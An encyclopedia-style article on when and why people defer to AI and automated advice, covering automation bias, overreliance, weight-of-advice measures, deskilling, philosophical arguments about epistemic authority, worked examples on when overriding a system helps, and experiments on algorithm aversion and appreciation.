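# Human deference to AI judgement: accepting machine answers and learning from stronger systems

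## What deference to a machine is and how it is measured

Deferring to a machine means adopting its answer because the machine gave it, in place of one's own judgement. Drivers defer to navigation apps, pilots to autopilots, doctors to diagnostic programs, and Go professionals to programs that play better than they do. Deferring is sensible when the machine is the better judge, as it often is. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study whether people defer in the right cases and what they can still do without the machine.

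A junior doctor in a busy emergency department is examining a patient with chest pain. She has the history, the heart trace and the blood tests, and the department's guideline also requires her to consult a newly bought AI system. (The scene comes from *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a paper on compensation for medical harm.) Suppose she first diagnoses acid reflux, the system outputs "heart attack", and she then writes "heart attack" in the notes.

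She may have gone back to the heart trace because of the output and found a change she had overlooked, in which case the judgement is still hers. Or she may have found nothing new and changed the diagnosis because the system is usually right, which is deference. Or she may still think the patient has reflux and have written "heart attack" only because the guideline obliges junior doctors to act on the output. In that case she obeyed a rule, and whoever wrote the guideline deferred to the system. A rough test is to ask what she would do if she learned that the output belonged to another patient. She would keep the new diagnosis if she had seen the change in the trace, and drop it if she had deferred. If the guideline were withdrawn instead, only the doctor who was obeying it would go back to reflux.

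Researchers use the term reliance for the observable act of following a system, such as a doctor acting on its recommendation, whatever the person feels or believes. Trust is the attitude behind that act. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. People can also distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do, and Love, Gronau and colleagues, in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on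 a simple averaging strategy* (2024), list several studies in which stated trust did not match behaviour.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes replacing one's own reasons with a system's output from adding the output to those reasons, perhaps with heavy weight. Replacement is deference in the full sense, while adding is closer to the ordinary weighing of evidence. Many experiments measure a mixture of the two.

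### Too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two kinds of error that result. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker underlined nothing. Someone who relies on a chatbot's summary of a contract may make either error, by acting on a clause the chatbot invented or by missing a real one it left out.

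Overreliance is following wrong advice when one could have done better without it. A student who has the right date in an essay and replaces it with a chatbot's wrong one has overrelied. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is an act, not a feeling, and give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Overreliance and automation bias overlap, but they can occur separately. The student might have overrelied even after checking the date carefully, because the source they found was misleading. Someone who never checks a machine that happens to be right shows automation bias without making an error, so the bias can go unnoticed for years.

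The opposite failure is to ignore or reject good advice, which researchers call under-reliance or, in older work, disuse. For example, a driver might ignore a correct warning about a traffic jam and lose an hour. Lee and See's review describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over a machine's even when the machine is at least as good.

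To avoid both failures, the doctor needs to know roughly how reliable she and the system each are. Calibration is the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. If she is 90% sure of each of 100 diagnoses and 70 of them are correct, she is overconfident. Lee and See also use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. A doctor whose trust in the system is well calibrated may still misjudge her own reliability.

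All of these concern single decisions, whereas deskilling builds up over many. It is a fall in unaided performance (how well a person does without the AI) that comes from working with a machine. For example, long use of a calculator may leave a person slower at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues think that loss is fairly harmless, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They worry more about language models, which are not yet reliably correct and which people use for writing, judgement and critical reasoning all at once.

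Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, where a trainee who always had the machine does not acquire the skill, and from mis-skilling, where a clinician absorbs the machine's mistakes into later reasoning. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a review, also distinguishes the erosion of expertise from lost opportunities to gain it. The distinction matters for measurement because a trainee who never had a skill will show no decline on any test.

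### Weight of advice

Most experiments on single decisions follow one sequence. A participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it (and 20 recruited novices, which matters for anyone who wants to apply the results to doctors). Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

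weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 20/40, or 0.5. Staying at 100 would score 0, and moving all the way to 140 would score 1. Psychologists developed the measure for advice between people, and it is now standard; *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples. According to Love and colleagues, the typical average is about 0.3, so people generally favour their own first estimate.

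*Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, states two conditions for the formula to give a well-defined value. The advice must differ from the first estimate, because otherwise the formula divides by zero and nobody can tell whether the person kept their estimate or followed the advice. The final estimate must also lie between the first estimate and the advice. A person who starts at 100, sees advice of 140 and gives a final estimate of 90 scores −0.25, and researchers have to decide whether to keep such answers.

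The average weight given to advice can hide how people use it. Love and colleagues describe a participant who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. This participant's average is 0.3, although they never moved 30% of the way toward the advice on any trial. People who give every piece of advice a little weight can have the same average, and only the spread of individual values distinguishes the two patterns.

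The formula also does not include the correct answer, so the weight of advice in the example is 0.5 whatever the correct figure was. The person who stopped at 120 moved too little if it was 140, moved the right amount if it was 120, and should not have moved if it was 100.

### The rate of following wrong advice

A diagnosis has no halfway point between reflux and a heart attack, so for choices among fixed answers researchers count switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a sorting by first answer, advice and final answer. With the case of under-reliance added, it looks like this:

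| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own | Under-reliance |

The table has no row for cases where the person and the machine agree from the start, because agreement does not show whether the person relied on the machine.

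The second measure, the rate at which people follow wrong advice, comes from the upper half of the table, but studies compute it in different ways that can give very different results. Suppose the system gives the doctor 20 wrong diagnoses. In 8 of these cases she had already made the same mistake. In the other 12 she was right at first, but in 6 of them she switches to the system's answer. She ends up with the wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%, while the advice overturned a correct judgement in 6 of 12, or 50%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, takes up an earlier proposal to count only the overturned correct judgements, which excludes mistakes people would have made anyway. This method requires a record of each person's first answer. In ordinary work people often see the machine's answer before they form their own, and then only the cruder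 count, which gives 70% in this example, is available.

A good AI system is seldom wrong, so experimenters who want enough errors to study usually add wrong answers to its advice deliberately. They choose the share of advice that is wrong, and it may be far from what users of the real product encounter.

### Unaided performance after the AI is removed

The third measure is how well people perform alone after working with the AI for a time, regardless of how they used its advice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) treats this as a separate outcome from how well the person and machine perform together, and Greengrass warns that people who do well with the AI may do worse once it is taken away.

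A comparison group that never had the AI is almost essential, because scores can change for other reasons. A group might score 70 on a first test, 85 with the AI and 62 afterwards without it. If the comparison group also fell from 70 to 64 because the last test was harder, the AI accounts for only 2 of the 8 points lost. When people are learning, a rising score can hide a shortfall. A class with the AI might climb from 40 to 50 while a class without it climbs from 40 to 60.

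### Why the system's accuracy has to be known

A high rate of following the system is not a fault in itself. Suppose the doctor and the system disagree in 100 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them and the doctor in the other 20. If she always follows the system, she gets 80 right. She also follows all 20 pieces of wrong advice, a rate of 100% on the second measure, but she cannot do better unless she can tell the bad outputs from the good ones. If the system were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, always following it would give her 30 correct diagnoses, while her own judgement would give her 70.

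In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. People overrely if their level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and underrely if it is lower. Guo and colleagues want to avoid a contradiction that arises when researchers simply count errors. In the earlier example, the system is right in 80 of 100 disagreements. If the doctor follows it in 90 of them, choosing the 10 exceptions at random, she gets 74 right on average. Of her 26 mistakes, 18 come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like overreliance, yet she would have got 80 right by always following the system.

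How often people follow the system is also separate from when they follow it. A colleague who also follows it in 90 cases, but rejects its recommendation in 10 cases where it is wrong, gets 90 right. Guo and colleagues therefore divide the loss into a part from following too much or too little and a part from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Reports of harm need the same caution. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when they were correct and raised them by 86.6% when they were not. If we take those figures at face value and assume the same starting error rate in both situations, the alerts reduce errors overall once they are right in about 60% of cases. In one of the early experiments on automation bias, Skitka's volunteers missed more events when an imperfect aid stayed silent, but still did better overall than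 those who had no aid. How much unaided performance matters depends on how often the person will have to manage alone, either because the system is down or because someone must notice that it is wrong.

### From autopilots to chatbots

Research on deference to machines began in cockpits and control rooms, where each machine did one job and people could check it against instruments. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system failed and which drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Psychologists then studied statistical prediction, where a person can accept or reject a formula's forecast, and were often surprised by how readily people rejected a good formula after seeing it err. Chess and Go engines, programs that play and evaluate positions, became superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the best human players,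 and after AlphaGo, Go professionals had a stronger player to study as well as to consult. Chatbots have widened the subject to almost any question a person can type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot's answer can be partly right, or a matter of opinion, while sounding fluent throughout. Someone who asks whether to leave a job has usually recorded no first estimate, and there is no agreed answer to score the advice against, so researchers cannot apply the first two measures without changing them.

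## Theories of why people defer and when they should

Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people defer to machines. These can all be true of the same person, but each implies that different things should raise or lower deference. Philosophers have asked whether deferring is rational, though they have mostly considered deference to human experts.

### Psychological accounts

People may defer to machines because their attention is limited. Someone who supervises a machine usually has other work, and the machine's task seems to require the least attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and complacency (too little monitoring of a machine), which others had usually treated separately. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete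 with the automated one for attention. A nurse who only has to watch a monitor should therefore catch most of its failures, but miss more of them when she also has to answer the phone. Limited attention explains omission errors better than it explains why someone would give up an answer they had already worked out.

People may also skip checking to save effort, even when nothing else competes for their time. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each chatbot answer and one answer in 50 is wrong, she spends an average of 500 minutes checking for every error she finds. That is worthwhile if an error would lose the case, but not if it would take an hour to fix. On this account, people should check more when checking is quick, when the stakes are high or when someone pays them for accuracy. Some researchers use "cognitive surrender" for the extreme case, in which a user adopts the chatbot's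 answer with hardly any thought.

Another possible cause is a belief that machines are objective and precise. Lange counts the absence of fatigue and social pressure among the real attractions of AI advice, but he also warns of a "veneer of objectivity" that is hard to remove. If this belief drives deference, people should give the same advice more weight when they think a computer produced it. The effect should be larger for arithmetic than for matters of taste, and it should shrink after a visible mistake, because the mistake contradicts the belief.

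Fluent wording may also lead people to defer. Between people, fluency is a fair clue to knowledge, since someone who does not know the capital of Kazakhstan tends to pause, hedge or say so. A language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Lange notes that AI systems do not show the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal a human expert's uncertainty. If readers take fluency as a sign of knowledge, rewording an answer without changing its content should change how many of them accept it. Experiments on wording and explanations can test this. Unlike the belief in machine objectivity, fluency should also sway readers who think a person wrote the answer.

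Finally, people may defer to shift responsibility. A radiologist who follows a system's wrong advice can blame the system, whereas one who overrules it has to defend the decision alone. If this theory is right, doctors will defer less when their hospital blames them for following bad advice. People who defer for this reason may also privately keep their own opinion, like a junior doctor who follows a guideline without agreeing with it.

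A bonus for correct answers would help to separate these accounts. People who deferred to save effort should check more, but the bonus should have little effect on those who already believe the answer because it reads well or came from a computer. Promising participants that nobody will trace their answers to them should mainly affect those who were worried about blame.

### The argument for replacing one's own reasons

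A person may defer out of laziness and still be right to defer, if the machine is the better judge. Joseph Raz developed the philosophical case for deferring to political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) holds that when someone is an authority for me on some question, the fact that they believe an answer replaces my other reasons rather than just adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption.

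The replaced reasons do not disappear. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, retells Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late, but neither that nor the price of a ticket plays any part in her decision.

Zagzebski gives two ways someone can qualify as an authority for me. I may judge, as conscientiously as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Or I may judge that a belief I take from them is more likely to survive my later reflection than one I work out myself. She sees no conflict between deferring and thinking for myself, because I use my own judgement to decide whom to trust.

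The main support for preemption is what Lackey calls the track-record argument. In Raz's version, which she quotes at length, it runs roughly as follows:

1. On some range of questions, the authority makes fewer mistakes than I do.
2. I want to be right on those questions as often as possible.
3. I have no other relevant information about which of us is right in a given case.
4. Suppose I make up my own mind first and then give the authority's verdict some extra weight. Where I end up agreeing with the authority, I make mistakes at its rate. Where I still contradict it, I go on making more mistakes than it does.
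5. So I do best if I adopt its verdict every time.
6. So its verdict should replace my own reasons.

Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which subjects predict the next colour of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the trials. If they cannot tell which trials will be red, they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. A person who usually follows a better judge but sometimes follows their own judgement for the sake of balance loses accuracy in the same way.

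Weighing may also go wrong because of the same fault that makes advice necessary. Lackey, though she rejects preemption, gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If this person weighs the colleague's opinion against their own beliefs, those beliefs and the way they do the weighing may be sexist.

### Objections and replies

Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers and weigh all expert testimony together with our other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses at a trial.

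One of her objections concerns the last step of the track-record argument. Someone could follow the authority every time without replacing any reasons, simply by giving its word so much weight that it always wins. They would be right exactly as often. This objection seems correct, and it means that an experimenter who records only final answers cannot tell the two ways of deferring apart. They come apart later, if the authority turns out to be bad. Lackey argues that someone who has ignored all other evidence for years will then have very little to fall back on. (Loss of skill through lack of practice would make matters worse.)

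Lackey also asks what to do when an authority gives absurd advice. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski says the patient is surer that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to health, so the doctor may lose the status of an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can reach this conclusion only by comparing the advice with what they already know, which is still a way of weighing it. She adds that people who grew up in a closed community may never find its leaders' claims absurd, because the leaders shaped the beliefs they would use to judge those claims. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, replies that this problem arises only if seeming superior is enough to make someone an authority. On his definition, an authority must really be in a better position to know, though he concedes that people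 will often misidentify authorities.

Lackey also proposes policies that she thinks would work better than constant deference, such as following an authority except when one knows, or is certain, that it is wrong. An exception for knowledge helps by definition, since nobody can know something false, but an exception for certainty helps only if people are right often enough when they feel certain, which is an empirical question.

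Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption by comparing it to an ordinary way of losing evidence. Fred sees some red objects and believes they are red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. The objects still look red to Fred, but he can no longer use their look as evidence of their colour. Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* argues that an expert's verdict has a similar effect on a layperson's evidence. The verdict gives the layperson reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated that evidence, so the layperson's own evaluation would only add a worse one.

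In Grundmann's version, an expert's verdict preempts only the layperson's reasons from the expert's own field. A layperson can still reject a claim because it contradicts itself or because other experts disagree. These checks will let through some true claims that sound absurd, and Grundmann thinks they should. He asks the reader to imagine a rope tied tightly around the equator and then lengthened by 12 metres. Most people guess it would still practically touch the ground, but it could hang 1.9 metres above it all the way round. Someone who trusted their sense of absurdity over a mathematician would get this wrong.

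The weak point is the assumption that the authority has already considered everything the layperson knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight and, after careful calculation, decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the tour by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed, but the instructor had quite possibly never considered Bocheński's calculations, which may have been good.

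Jäger discusses an answer that Constantin and Grundmann give for some such cases. In one example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. On their account, the layperson's method is as good as the astronomer's, so the question is no longer within the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority in the same way if the layperson did see the comet.

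In practice the two sides hold fairly similar views. Jäger counts himself among the moderate critics, who accept that replacing one's own reasons can be right when one is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Grundmann, on the other side, allows exceptions. They disagree mainly about how often a person knows something relevant that the authority has not already used.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

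The track-record argument relies only on error rates, so it applies to a good thermometer as well as to a good doctor. Lange accepts this and argues that some AI systems are epistemic authorities because they are better placed than their users to find the truth in some domain. He thinks they can be authorities without having beliefs or intending to communicate. In his view, AI systems so plausibly play this role already that definitions requiring beliefs must be mistaken. A defender of those definitions could equally conclude that the systems only seem to be authorities.

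Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue the opposite, that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities and character of the knower. According to *New Publication*, a summary by the University of Zurich institute IBME, they grant AI systems, including large language models, only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Jäger's chapter suggests a position in between. He observes that we do speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but that people made them, so the authority of persons is arguably more basic.

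Part of this dispute is about what to call a reliable machine, but a more practical difference is that nobody can hold a machine to account. Jäger describes a view of testimony on which a speaker who tells us something offers an assurance, and we may send anyone who challenges the claim back to the speaker. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who was away when her patient's scans arrived. A competent colleague tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda passes this on to the patient. She may well know that it is true, but Lackey thinks she should not assert it as an expert, because she could not answer the patient's questions. A doctor who repeats a machine's unexplained diagnosis is in a similar position, except that she has no colleague to go back to. The diagnosis is no less likely to be right, but she cannot explain or defend it.

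Grundmann's defence of preemption is also harder to apply to AI. It assumes that the expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence, and a program that reads only heart traces has no information about what the patient said. Lange worries that users will assume the system has taken their reasons into account, because it is so often right. He therefore recommends deferring by default, with four exceptions:

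- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a version of the weighing view, although in everyday use it would look much like preemption with a list of exceptions. He thinks few current systems deserve such deference, because developers would have to show sustained accuracy and give users a way to notice failures. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close. A general chatbot is a harder case, because people ask it about almost everything and nobody can have tested it on every subject.

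### When overriding the system helps

The value of such exceptions depends on how accurate the person and the system are. Suppose the junior doctor and the system each answer yes or no to whether a patient is having a heart attack. The system is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to be wrong in the cases where she is wrong. Out of 100 cases, on average:

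- both are right in 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63
- only the system is right in 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27
- only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7
- both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3

They disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of those, or 79%. If she follows it in a share *f* of the disagreements, without any clue as to who is right, the number of cases she gets right is

63 + 27*f* + 7(1 − *f*) = 70 + 20*f*

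She gets 90 right if she always defers, 80 if she defers half the time and 70 if she never does. Raz's argument is correct here, since deferring only some of the time lowers her accuracy. But if she could pick out the 7 cases in which only she is right, she would get 97, so overriding can add at most 7 correct answers.

She therefore gains by overriding only where some further sign makes her own answer more likely right than not. Her confidence might be such a sign. Let *c* be how often she is right when she feels as sure as she does now, and let *s* be how often the system is right in cases of that kind. If errors are independent within those cases, the chance that she is right when they disagree is

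*c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *c*)]

This is more than one half exactly when *c* is greater than *s*. If she is right 80% of the time when she feels this sure, and the system is right 90% of the time, she will be right in 31% of their disagreements, so she should defer even though 80% is well above her usual accuracy.

Now suppose she feels certain in 200 out of 1,000 cases and is right in 95% of them. She and the system will disagree in 28 of the 200, and she will be right in 19 of those. If she overrides the system in all 28 and defers everywhere else, her score rises from 900 to 910. If she is right in only 85% of the cases where she feels certain, they will disagree in 44 and she will be right in 17. The same policy then lowers her score to 890. Even 95% accuracy would be too low if those cases are also easy for the system and it gets 98% of them right.

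Errors may not be independent either. A doctor and a system may miss the same unusual heart attacks, for example because such cases are rare in both her training and the system's data. The table keeps their accuracies at 70% and 90% and changes only how many mistakes they share.

| Both wrong (of 100 cases) | Disagreements | System right when they disagree | Right when they agree | Best possible score |
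|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 (75%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 100 |
| 3 (independent errors) | 34 | 27 (79%) | 63 of 66 (95%) | 97 |
| 7 | 26 | 23 (88%) | 67 of 74 (91%) | 93 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 (100%) | 70 of 80 (88%) | 90 |

In every row the system is right in 20 more of the disagreements than she is, so however correlated their mistakes are, overriding is never sensible without some further sign that the system is wrong. The more mistakes they share, the less she can gain by overriding. In the bottom row she is wrong in every case where the system is wrong, so no override can help.

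Agreement also becomes less reassuring. Jäger discusses Katherine Dormandy's argument that when an authority agrees with us, our reason and the authority's word together support the belief better than the authority's word alone. This holds when errors are independent, because agreement then raises the chance of being right from 90% to 95%. In the bottom row, agreement lowers the chance to 88%.

Information the system lacks can change the result much more. When the doctor and the system disagree in the original example, the odds are 27 to 7 that the system is right. Suppose the patient then tells her something that the system never received and that she had not used in her first answer. For her answer to become the more likely one, this fact must be more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as likely to come up if she is right as if the system is right. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become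 70 to 27 in her favour, which gives her a 72% chance of being right.

She may also know something about the system. If its developers tested it only on adults and it is right 60% of the time with teenagers, her own 70% makes her the better judge, and she will be right in 61% of their disagreements about teenagers. If a second system is also right 90% of the time, makes independent errors and agrees with her, the two systems cancel out and she is 70% likely to be right. Agreement between two systems that learned from the same data would be much weaker evidence, because they may share their mistakes.

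A doctor may have reason to act on a suspicion even when it is probably wrong. If she suspects a heart attack and the system's answer is no, then under the original figures she has about a one in five chance of being right. A missed heart attack can kill, so she should probably order another test before sending the patient home.

All of these rules assume that people have some sign of who is right and can use it. The psychological accounts give reasons to doubt this. Wrong outputs may be about as fluent as right ones, and the fear of blame may be about as strong in both cases. People who defer for these reasons should give up a right answer for wrong advice about as often as they give up a wrong answer for right advice. If people can tell right advice from wrong, they should switch to right advice more often.

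## Experiments comparing machine advice with human advice

Experimenters can test whether people treat advice differently because a machine gave it. They either let people choose between a machine's forecasts and a person's, or give everyone the same advice and change only the description of its source. The best-known studies of the first kind seem to contradict the best-known studies of the second.

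### Losing faith in a model after seeing it err

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasting and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as grades and parole violations better than people did. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. People still often preferred the human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies testing a possible explanation, that people give up on a formula once they see it make mistakes.

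In one experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of several real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also forecast the ranks from the same facts. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

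People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, although choosing it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts). Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, who ranked US states by number of airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecaster perform, and the model did better in 83% of these cases. Even the people who saw the model do better chose it less often than those who had not seen it perform, though in the smaller airline study that difference could be due to chance.

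Seeing a human err did not put people off the human in the same way. In the admissions study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model make forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after 15 forecasts of their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

One reason may be that people expect too much of a model. Participants in the larger airline study who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. This fits the theory that people defer to machines because they believe machines are precise. However, the same participants thought they would get 17 states exactly right themselves, and people got about 2. Participants with practice gave estimates about half as high, 15 for the model and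 8 for themselves. So people learned from their mistakes enough to lower their estimates, but this did not make them give up on their own forecasting. They also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This was little reason to choose a human here, because participants got no feedback on the paid forecasts.

The model's advantage was also hard to see in the admissions task. At the rates implied by the bonuses, participants would see about 2.7 hits from the model in 15 forecasts and 2.1 from themselves. The advantage was much more obvious in the airline task, and the aversion was weaker. The published test statistics can be used to estimate how much seeing the model affected participants' choices, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (it decided the choice). The estimate is about 0.38 for the admissions study and 0.15 for the larger airline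 study. The comparison is rough because the participants differed too. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that a large enough advantage would persuade people to choose the model, but they did not test how large it would have to be.

### The same advice with different labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only the label. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the others read that it was the average of those estimates. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice with the algorithm label (a weight of advice of 0.45) and 30% with the human one. At these averages, someone who first guessed 140 pounds would revise to about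 150 with the algorithm label and 147 with the human one, both far below the man's actual weight of 164.

Participants also gave more weight to machine advice than to human advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). The gap was about as wide for dating as for body weight, which would be surprising if people favoured machine advice because they believed machines were objective. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

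People may prefer algorithms because they reasonably guess that the advice will be better. In one experiment, 75% of participants chose advice from an algorithm over advice from another participant. One stranger is a poor source of advice, so this choice does not require any special faith in machines. The dating and song experiments are fairer, because they described the human advice as coming from 48 or 275 people. Even so, the algorithm only averaged, and participants could reasonably have supposed that it did something more sophisticated.

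### How both findings can be true

Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been. They point out that Dietvorst's participants also favoured the model, or were indifferent, before they saw it perform. The results are compatible if people view algorithms favourably at first and then lose confidence in them faster than in human advisers.

People's willingness to rely on a machine also depends on whether the alternative is another person's judgement or their own. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 new participants, none of whom had seen any forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have the model's estimate determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own opinion. That preference cannot explain all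 of the distrust, because in one of Dietvorst's studies, where 354 people chose between the model and a stranger, those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it than those who had not.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a different suggestion, that Logg's participants were deciding for other people while participants in studies of algorithm aversion were deciding for themselves. This might apply to the dating experiment, but it does not explain the results for song charts or body weight, because those participants were not deciding for anyone else.

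The studies also used different standards. Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave to an algorithm with the weight they gave to other people. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people's choices with the choice that would have paid best. Someone who gives a weight of 0.45 to almost perfect advice can show appreciation by Logg's standard and still use the advice too little.

Finally, Dietvorst's participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's for every paid round, whereas people who revise an estimate can follow the advice partly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People may therefore resist algorithms partly because they don't want to hand over the whole decision.

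### Where people prefer AI and where they prefer humans

Whether people prefer AI or human advice also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require treating them as an individual. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and humans for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

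Qin and colleagues measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. They found appreciation when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and aversion otherwise (*d* = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). Suppose some people rate an AI adviser and others rate a human one, and both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width. A random AI rating will then be higher than a random human rating 50% of the time when *d* is 0, 58% when it is 0.27 and 36% when it is −0.50. Both effects are therefore moderate, and many people in each situation have the opposite preference.

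Studies also differ a great deal. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the following results with eight outliers removed. The last column shows the range expected to contain the true effect in 80% of similar new studies.

| AI compared with humans | Individual treatment | Average *d* | 80% range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
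| More capable | Necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Less capable | Necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Less capable | Unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Even in the top row, about one in five new studies should find a preference for humans. The second row is the main evidence that capability is not enough, but it comes from only 14 samples.

In the supplement, the researchers also sorted tasks by how emotional they were instead of by the need for individual treatment. Where AI seemed more capable, *d* was 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones. Where it seemed less capable, the figures were −0.53 and −0.50. These results give little support to the common idea that people reject machines in emotional matters once perceived capability is taken into account.

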